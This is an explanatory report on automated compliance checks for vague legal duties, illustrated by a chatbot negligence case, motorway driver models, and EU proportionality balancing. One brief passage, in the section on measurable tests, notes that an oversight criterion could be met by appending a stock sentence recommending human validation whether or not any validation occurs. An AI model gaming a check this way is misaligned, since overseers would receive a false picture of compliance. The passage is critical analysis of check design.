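# Checking AI systems automatically against vague legal duties

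## Vague legal duties and what an automatic check must do

An automated check of a legal duty is a procedure that takes evidence about an AI system and returns a verdict on whether its use meets the duty, without a person judging each case. Companies and public bodies want such checks because a deployed system is subject to many sets of rules and produces more output than lawyers could read. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* that more than 2,000 distinct rules applied to MyCity, a chatbot run by New York City. Some legal requirements are easy to turn into a test, such as the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is a machine. Others use open-ended terms, such as requirements that a company take reasonable care, adopt appropriate measures or act proportionately.

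In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied one such duty to a customer chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held that Air Canada had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. It found that the airline had breached this duty and ordered it to pay $812.02.

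Suppose an engineer at another airline wants to turn that duty into a test. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, did not specify an acceptable error rate or a sufficient amount of testing. Rivers reasoned from what Air Canada had left unexplained, such as why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was running. Even if the engineer measured exactly how often their chatbot is wrong, they would not know whether their airline had complied, because the duty is to take care, and a company can make a mistake despite taking care or avoid one by luck.

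### Open texture

Part of the trouble is a feature of language that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann named "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines it exactly. A term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. In Waismann's example, chemists find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Past usage would not determine whether to call it gold, because nobody had ever needed to decide. A more ordinary example is "mother", which caused little difficulty until one woman could supply the ovum and another carry the child.

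Open texture differs from ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings and the reader must pick one. To "sanction" a practice, for example, can mean to approve it or to punish it. Open texture also differs from ordinary vagueness, where a word like "heap" or "pink" has no sharp boundary. People can remove vagueness by agreeing on a boundary. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Waismann thought this could not work for open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the next gap will appear. A developer who has to check that a company answers complaints "promptly" can make the term precise by choosing 48 hours, even if that limit is unwise. But if the developer writes a sensible test of care for a chatbot that answers questions, the test may give no guidance once the chatbot can issue refunds.

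The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the term into law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but people can dispute whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why better drafting could not remove every dispute of this kind. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully settled their aims. Those who wanted a quiet park had never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. In Hart's view, an official has to choose whether the toy car is close enough to the plain cases in the respects that matter. Canons of interpretation narrow that choice but do not remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

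The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), denied that matching words to facts could settle even the clear core of cases. He asked whether the park rule would bar a working army truck that citizens wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He then imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations and two men arrested under it. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. A program that checked only for sleep would convict the passenger and release the man with the blanket, which is the opposite of what the law was evidently meant to do.

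Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the station example because one can argue that an immobilised truck is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger is asleep on any reading. But he draws a different lesson from it, namely that Fuller's cases are striking only because the words have a plain meaning that conflicts with good sense. Legal systems differ in how far they let officials depart from the words when that happens. A check therefore needs an interpretive strategy, a stated way of reading the legal text (such as by its wording or its purpose), for easy cases as well as hard ones.

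Scholars still dispute how Hart's idea of open texture relates to Waismann's. Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that the two men described different phenomena, and that Hart's is closer to what lawyers ordinarily call vagueness. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law must have an open texture beyond that of its language. Checking can use a narrower sense that both could accept, in which a legal term has open texture when its wording does not settle how it applies to cases nobody foresaw.

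### Rules and standards

The gaps in the meaning of "vehicle" are accidental, but those in "reasonable care" are deliberate. Lawyers describe this difference as one between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes what it requires in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with care, leaves much of that to whoever applies it. Hart called due care in negligence the most famous standard in Anglo-American law, and observed that people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them.

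Hart argues that legislatures use vague duties where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule. Lawmakers can forbid killing by rule because few other facts about a killing change how people judge it, and they can list the exceptions, such as self-defence. Precautions are harder to specify by rule because their burden depends more on the situation. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is usually a trivial burden, but the delay could be fatal if the driver is taking a man with severe bleeding to hospital.

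*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, treats the choice between rules and standards as one about timing. Officials decide a rule's content before people act and a standard's content afterwards. The legislature has to work out a rule's content only once, whereas under a standard, people who want to comply have to guess at the content and a court has to work it out when a dispute arises. In a much simplified form, let F be the extra effort of settling the content in advance, c the extra effort a standard requires each time someone has to apply it, and n the number of times that happens. The rule takes less effort overall when n × c is greater than F. This is the case for speed limits, because millions of drivers face much the same question about how fast to drive. For conduct that is rare, varied or new, n is small for any one situation and F is large. A rule written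 for such conduct anyway is likely to prohibit harmless acts or miss harmful ones. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be intricate and a court can apply a standard crudely.

A divided legislature may also choose open wording so that it can agree on a text and leave the dispute to the courts. Hart also described a halfway arrangement, in which the legislature requires something like a "safe system" of work and an expert body then writes specific rules for each industry.

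The builders of an automatic check must write its instructions before the conduct happens, so they have to settle early what the legislature chose to leave until later. They do this by operationalising the duty, which means replacing it, for the purpose of checking, with something they can measure or decide by a stated procedure. Their interpretation usually has no power to bind a court. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about compliance in general, with the EU AI Act as its example: an organisation has to interpret the law before it can design any mechanism for obeying it.

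### The parts of a check

The verifier that Pitis and colleagues built, a fairly small language model, uses an AI agent's trace as evidence: the instructions and conversation the agent received, the results from its tools, and the reply or action it produced. The verifier checks the trace against a list of yes/no questions and can get through 1,000 of them in under two seconds. It can't check a rule if the trace doesn't show whether the rule was followed, which seriously limits its use for a duty of care. A trace from Air Canada's chatbot would have contained the false answer about fares, but nothing about whether anyone had tested the chatbot before launch or corrected earlier errors.

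The check also needs an interpretation of the duty. Pitis and colleagues accept a question like "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" but reject one that asks whether a response complies with all relevant regulations of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Someone must first break the broad question into narrower ones, and the verifier then checks only those. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's coverage of the original rule depends on this translation, which they have no general way to validate. The verifier's answers could therefore all be correct even though the company breached the duty.

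The verdict comes next, and here it can be yes, no or "not applicable". "Not applicable" can mean that the rule is irrelevant to the case, or that it applies but the trace lacks the facts to decide it. An operator can ignore an irrelevant rule but may need to escalate a case that the check cannot decide reliably, which means passing it to a person. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separate questions about a rule's preconditions to tell the two situations apart.

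Escalation to human reviewers is easy to set up badly. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent, designed for Canadian and Quebec law, that scores a text for compliance and passes anything above 0.80. The agent rewrites a failing text up to three times, then sends the case to a human reviewer if the score is still too low, with high priority if the last score is below 0.40. The reviewer therefore never sees a text that deserved to fail but scored 0.85, or one that scored well on a doubtful reading of the law.

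Finally, somebody must have the authority to correct the check. A compliance officer may do so day to day, but a court or regulator ultimately decides what a legal duty means, and the check's interpretation must be updated to follow their rulings. For example, if an airline's check excused a false chatbot answer whenever the answer linked to a correct page, the airline would have to remove that exception after *Moffatt*.

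Designers have three main ways to get from the duty to a verdict. They can use measurable tests, which replace the duty with quantities or questions that have definite answers. They can reason from decided cases, comparing the new situation with earlier ones that have recorded outcomes and usually recorded reasons. Or they can rely on model judgement, giving a trained model the facts and the duty and taking its answer as the verdict.

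Tests are the most familiar of these. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn privacy regulation into checklists and executable decision trees. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) breaks human oversight into four questions for annotators. One is whether a response in a high-impact setting explicitly recommends human validation before anyone acts. The question is clear, but adding a stock sentence to every response would satisfy it, whether or not a human ever validated anything.

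Cases and trained models both depend on examples, and it can be unclear which features of an example matter. Hart illustrated this with a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how one behaves. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand and whether he may put the hat back on inside. He manages because he knows roughly what adults care about on such occasions. A judge reading an earlier decision faces the same problem but can use the court's reasons. A model trained only on facts and outcomes doesn't have those reasons, and it may predict the outcomes from features that didn't justify them.

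### Agreement scores and the missing answer key

The builders of a check need correct answers to measure how often it is right. A calibrated radar gun supplies them for a speed limit, but courts have usually ruled on few comparable cases when a duty is contested. Expert opinions are often the only answers available, so it is important to know whether the experts agree.

Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement score for two judges, corrects for this:

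κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Suppose two lawyers each decide whether 100 chatbot deployments met a duty of reasonable care:

| | B: duty met | B: duty not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: duty met** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **A: duty not met** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

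The two lawyers agree on 70 of the 100 cases. Lawyer A answers "met" 60% of the time and lawyer B 50%, so by chance alone both would answer "met" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and "not met" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A check that matched lawyer A perfectly would get 30 of the 100 cases wrong when judged by lawyer B's answers.

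Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same answer. If the lawyers both said "met" in 88 cases and "not met" in 2, and disagreed in the other 10, with each saying "met" in five of them, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.23. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave top marks to most of a model's summaries of court judgments. The paper calls kappa unstable in such conditions and relies on another chance-corrected measure. Krippendorff's alpha, a related score, works with any number of judges and allows for missing answers.

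A high agreement score also means less when the judges are models. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different providers classified passages of privacy policies and reached 0.858 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The paper attributes this to clear instructions and a manageable task, but warns that the models probably share much of their training data and so may make the same mistakes. By comparison, three human experts on AI regulation read each excerpt in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test set for compliance assessment, and reached only moderate agreement.

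People disagree even about which terms in a law are open. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to find the open-textured terms in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and had 12 human annotators assess the output. Agreement between the annotators was low, as earlier research had found. The study's definition of open texture is wider than Waismann's and covers vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged terms that were correct with the share of correct terms that were flagged. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.84 and Meta's llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.67.

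Both of the main models date from 2023 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the F1 scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The disagreement between annotators is a more lasting problem, since even a better model cannot match people who disagree with each other. However, the amount of disagreement may depend on the task. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) tested 26 participants in pairs and reported an average kappa of 0.7, which is fairly high. A developer could still use a model's list of open terms to decide which clauses a lawyer should read first. Treating every unlisted clause as safe to automate would be riskier, because different annotators might well have listed some of them.

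## Automated driving and the careful human driver

Traffic law requires people to drive with care. When a computer drives, an authority has to judge whether it drives carefully before the vehicle goes on sale, without seeing it in most of the situations it will meet. For a few motorway situations, regulators address this by simulating a careful human driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force. They expect an automated car to avoid any crash that the simulated driver would have avoided.

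### The legal wording in late 2026

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Section 2, which contains this wording, does not define "careful" or "competent".

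The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses similar words. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads until they signal the driver to take over. Authorities use it for type approval, in which they approve a design before the manufacturer sells cars built to it. The system must not pose an unreasonable risk, which an annex defines as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". It must also not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

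Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stop. Another text, Regulation 185, is meant to cover automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved it in June 2026, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

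The British statement is also still a draft, which the Department for Transport published as *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation ends on 9 September and the full regime is expected in the second half of 2027. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act. The draft lists ten kinds of good driving behaviour but sets no numerical target. Authorities already apply Regulation 157, which does contain numbers.

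### How Regulation 157 simulates a careful driver

In a cut-in, a slower car in the next lane suddenly moves in front of the automated car. An annex to Regulation 157 contains two computer models of how a competent and careful driver would respond. An assessor can run the same cut-in with the modelled driver in place of the automated system. A crash counts as preventable only if the modelled driver avoids it, and the automated car should avoid every preventable crash.

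In the simpler of the two, which can be called the threshold model, the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander a little within their lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds. The deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

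These values give a stopping distance of about 42 metres from 60 km/h on a dry road:

| Phase | Value in the regulation | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 6.7 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 12.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s to reach 0.774 g | 9.5 m |
| Full braking to a standstill | 0.774 g | 13.6 m |
| **Total** | | **42.3 m** |

In a cut-in the driver rarely has to stop, because the other car is also moving forward. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at a steady 40 km/h, so that the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. The modelled driver uses up 6.4 metres of the gap before braking and another 3.6 metres while slowing to the other car's speed. The driver can therefore avoid a crash only if the gap is at least about 10 metres when the other car drifts beyond its normal wandering. A crash is preventable if the gap is 12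 metres but not if it is 8 metres, in which case the model gives no reason to fail an automated car that crashes.

The annex offers these models as guidance, while the main text contains a binding formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where TTC is the time to collision and v is the closing speed. The formula allows enough time to lose the closing speed at 6 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. In the example it comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. Its measuring point is later than the model's: the other car's front tyre must already be 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The duty also applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

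The annex's second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, replaces the single threshold with degrees of danger. It first checks whether the other car, on its present course, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed. It then rates the danger from 0 to 1 on two scales, one for a gap that is too short for comfort and one for an imminent crash. The modelled driver brakes gently for a slight risk, at up to 4 m/s², and harder for an imminent crash, at up to 6 m/s². This driver can therefore start braking earlier, though with less force.

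Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers on public roads. In each one, the driver had braked for a car cutting in and avoided it. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model respond instead. The threshold model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the human drivers.

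Because the sample contained only events in which the driver avoided a crash, it inevitably overstated how well human drivers perform. But only three of the 685 events from which the sample was drawn were crashes, so the selection probably does not explain the whole difference. The two errors also have opposite effects on approval. If the modelled driver brakes too late, an automated car can be approved despite crashes that careful people avoid, and if it brakes too early, the car must perform better than most careful people to be approved. Olleja and colleagues conclude that such models need substantial improvement before being used in regulation.

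### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a different translation of the duty in 2017. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the duty of care in tort law, which governs compensation for civil wrongs. They turned one interpretation of it into a set of formulas that they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

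d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

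The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car starts to brake only after that. If the rear car has kept a distance of at least d, it will stop in time. Further rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions about braking and response times held.

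The safe distance given by the formula depends heavily on the chosen values. For the fuzzy model, Regulation 157 gives a response time of 0.75 seconds and front-car braking of 7 m/s². With these values, if two cars are travelling at 60 km/h and the rear car holds its speed while it responds, the safe distance is 27.4 metres when the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², which the regulation calls comfortable. It falls to 15.8 metres when the rear car brakes at the regulation's maximum of 6 m/s². The formula cannot determine which of these distances a careful driver would leave. The fuzzy model uses nearly the same expression to calculate both a safe and an unsafe distance, and treats a following distance between those two values as partly dangerous.

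The regulation's models test whether a careful driver could have avoided a crash after another car created the danger, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules, mainly tests whether the automated car created it. Under these rules, a car that keeps its distance and responds properly when another car cuts in too closely is not to blame for the collision. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, proposed three possible standards in their review of automated driving. One was close to Mobileye's: a car as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The Department for Transport reports that respondents were divided over the options.

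### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, built its own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that the scene is departing from what a driver would expect, so it reacts quickly to an abrupt swerve and more slowly to an ambiguous drift.

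In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move, once with NIEON and once with Waymo's software. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The sample was small, and Waymo designed both the benchmark and the system under test. Even so, the result shows how much the benchmark matters, because an attentive driver still failed to prevent more than a third of these crashes.

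Evidence from real driving now matters far more than this simulation. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Separate research using data from Waymo examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

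These figures compare Waymo with drivers in general, including those who are drunk or distracted, while the legal benchmark is a careful and competent driver. The difference may not matter much in practice, because on the serious-injury figure Waymo would fall short of that benchmark only if careful drivers' crash rate were less than 15% of the comparison group's. But the department points out that the figures come from American roads and a single operator. In its draft principles, it calls for comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances.

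### Who chose the numbers, and what they leave out

Unlike a company's own reading of a duty, the numbers in Regulation 157 have official standing, much like the expert-written industry rules that Hart described. But Olleja and colleagues found no source or rationale in the regulation for the threshold model's values, such as the 0.75 seconds a careful driver is assumed to need to start braking. They had to turn to a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, for some of the background. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes the software for the fuzzy model. Industry also took part in the drafting. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a July 2021 paper by carmakers and parts suppliers headed "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model".

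Both models cover only three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. In all three, the modelled driver can brake but not steer. The models can therefore class a crash as unpreventable when a real driver might have avoided it by swerving onto an empty hard shoulder. Neither model covers unusual scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a carriageway.

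Careful driving also includes courtesy, such as slowing down to let somebody merge. The driver models leave this out because it doesn't determine whether a crash happens, but Regulation 157 elsewhere sets a numerical limit for one part of it. An automated car that changes lanes must not force an approaching car to slow down unreasonably. Unless traffic rules are more specific, this means the approaching car should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². The limit protects drivers from being cut off, but it doesn't require the automated car to let anyone merge.

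Justified rule-breaking is harder to express as a measurement. Hart's driver with a badly bleeding passenger had a good reason not to stop at the crossing, and no reaction time or braking force can represent that reason. Regulation 157 allows some exceptions that its drafters foresaw. For instance, an automated car may move partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle if it cannot change lanes completely. The British Act is more flexible in one respect, since a vehicle counts as driving legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. But this test depends on how often infractions happen, so crossing a solid line to make way for an ambulance would count the same as crossing it through carelessness.

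### Whether passing would settle a negligence claim

Regulatory approval would help a manufacturer that was sued after a crash, but it would probably not decide the case. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who complies with a regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. A court could therefore weigh the burden of a further precaution against the harm it was likely to prevent, even if the regulator had not required it.

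Regulation 157 allows for such a finding. Approval means that an authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle type to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime. The general duty is also wider than the driver models, because the car must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The annex anticipates that automated systems will prevent some crashes that a human could not. In the earlier example with a gap of 8 metres, a car whose sensors detected the danger at once might have had time to brake. Its manufacturer could not easily defend a failure to brake by pointing out that a person would have been slower.

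A negligence claim may also concern conduct that a driving simulation does not cover. Suppose a manufacturer learns from incident reports that its cars notice motorcyclists late when the sun is low, and takes a year to release a fix. The cars might still pass every cut-in test. A court would examine emails and engineering records to find out what the manufacturer knew, what it could have done and how long it waited. In Great Britain an injured person might not have to prove any of this. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

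### The case for a fixed test, and the move away from it

Defenders of numerical tests can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer a fixed test to an undefined appeal to care. Manufacturers can read the test before they design a car, and two authorities that run it on the same data should reach the same verdict. Outsiders can also check it. Olleja and colleagues could identify the threshold model's late braking because they had its parameters and an open-source version, and regulators can correct a parameter once it is shown to be wrong. An examiner's private sense of what a careful driver would do is much harder to check. This argument is strongest for situations like motorway cut-ins, which are frequent and similar enough to meet Kaplow's conditions for settling the content of a duty in advance.

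The case for automatic checking is weaker for driving in general. Regulation 185 extends to cars that need no human driver. Its benchmark is still a competent and careful human driver, but Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They depend more on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as the required support for that argument.

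The British government considered another kind of numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. The Department for Transport argues that early trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. The statistics support this. If careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it could show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The department adds that risk varies between types of road, that some local police data are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late for a decision made before deployment.

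It proposes judging behaviour instead, including whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, adapts to the weather and behaves predictably. One assessment framework for automated vehicles is already based on British driving examiners' methods. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparable approach that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Judging behaviour this way covers far more of driving than three motorway scenarios do, but it brings back the human judgement that the simulated driver was meant to replace. In workshops for the department, members of the public often found "careful and competent" ambiguous without further explanation.

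Proposed guidance for Regulation 185 would leave much of that explanation to manufacturers. Each manufacturer would be asked to explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Two manufacturers could then win approval with different accounts of what a careful driver does, and the authority would have to decide whether each account was good enough.

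## Proportionality and a hiring algorithm under EU discrimination law

The driver models in Regulation 157 address only whether a careful person could have avoided a crash. Other open-ended duties require weighing, for example, an employer's interest in choosing good staff against the harm to a group whose members it rejects more often. European courts do this with a proportionality test. EU discrimination law applies the test to hiring criteria that look neutral but put women or another protected group at a disadvantage, whether a manager or a program uses them. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for hiring systems.

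### The stages of the test

A court asks up to four questions about a measure that burdens people. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Is it suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim? Is it necessary, or would a less harmful measure work as well? Is the aim important enough to justify the harm? Lawyers call the last question balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense.

Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and gives credit for an unbroken employment record, because the company wants staff who will stay. If more women than men have had career breaks, the software will tend to rank women lower. The company would have to defend the criterion at each stage:

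| Stage | Question | What a program can measure | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | May an employer pursue longer service at women's expense? | Nothing | Whether the law accepts the aim |
| Suitability | Do people with unbroken records stay longer? | The link in past staff records | How strong the link must be |
| Necessity | Would another criterion work as well and exclude fewer women? | The accuracy and disparity of other models | How much accuracy or money the employer must give up |
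| Balance | Is the longer service worth the harm? | The months gained and the number of women affected | How much each of these matters |

Even the measurable parts have gaps. The company knows how long its own staff stayed, but not how long the applicants it rejected, whom the criterion affects most, would have stayed. The necessity stage already involves some balancing, although it looks better suited to a computer because an engineer can train many models and compare them. Suppose the present model correctly predicts who will stay for two years in 74% of cases, while a model that ignores career breaks manages 73% and halves the gap between men and women. Whether the second model works "as well" depends on how much one percentage point of accuracy is worth.

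Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) made comparisons of this kind in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. They used three standard datasets, on reoffending, income and law students, to train classifiers under a constraint that pushed outcomes for different groups closer together. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, so an engineer has to look for a less harmful model of acceptable quality in each case and cannot assume that one exists.

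### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing is the stage that looks least like a calculation, yet the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), wrote a formula for it. The idea behind it is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The formula is

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

where the number 1 marks the right that the measure restricts and 2 marks the competing principle:

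- I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the competing principle would suffer without the measure.
- W₁ and W₂ are the importance of each in general, apart from the case. The right to life, for example, has more weight than a general freedom to act as one likes.
- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Interference and general importance each take the value 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability takes the value 1 if the assumptions are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate that balancing cannot resolve, and Alexy treats it as an area of discretion.

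Alexy's simplest example is a German decision on health warnings for tobacco. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the duty to print warnings as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, so I₁ is 1. The health risks of smoking are serious, so I₂ is 4. If the other values are the same on both sides, they cancel out and the result is ¼, which is below 1, so the warnings are justified. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference, which would raise the result to 4/4 = 1, a stalemate.

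One objection is that the numbers only record a judgement that somebody has already made. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that weighing had no rational standards and so took place arbitrarily or by unreflective habit, and the constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink, who thought it was ultimately subjective. One of Alexy's own examples supports the objection, because both of its outcomes depend on grades that the formula does not produce. A court had ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay DM 12,000 to a paraplegic reserve officer for calling him a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression (4). It considered "born Murderer" a moderate injury at most (2), because the magazine had attached similar joke labels to several people, including the federal president.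 The result is 4/2 = 2, so the magazine did not have to pay for that phrase. The court considered "cripple" a serious injury, which gives 4/4 = 1, and it upheld the damages for that insult.

Alexy accepts that the real premises are judgements, not numbers, but replies that applying an ordinary rule depends on judgements too. German law, for example, punishes treacherous killing as murder, and a court can deduce a life sentence for someone who killed a sleeping person only after deciding that such a killing is treacherous. In both kinds of reasoning, the formal structure shows which judgements the conclusion needs, and lawyers can then argue for or against each one. Alexy also denies that legal grades could ever be precise. He thinks people can understand and defend at most three grades, or sometimes nine, and he rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

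This is a good defence of balancing as a form of argument, but it is little help in building an automated check, which needs the grades as inputs. If the career-break criterion does serious harm to women and the employer's gain is moderate, the result is 4/2 = 2 and the criterion fails. If an assessor regrades the harm as moderate, the result is 1. Measurement is more clearly useful for the reliability terms. If the harm and the gain are both moderate but the evidence that the criterion improves retention is only plausible, the result is 2 / (2 × ½) = 2, and the employer loses because it did not test its software properly.

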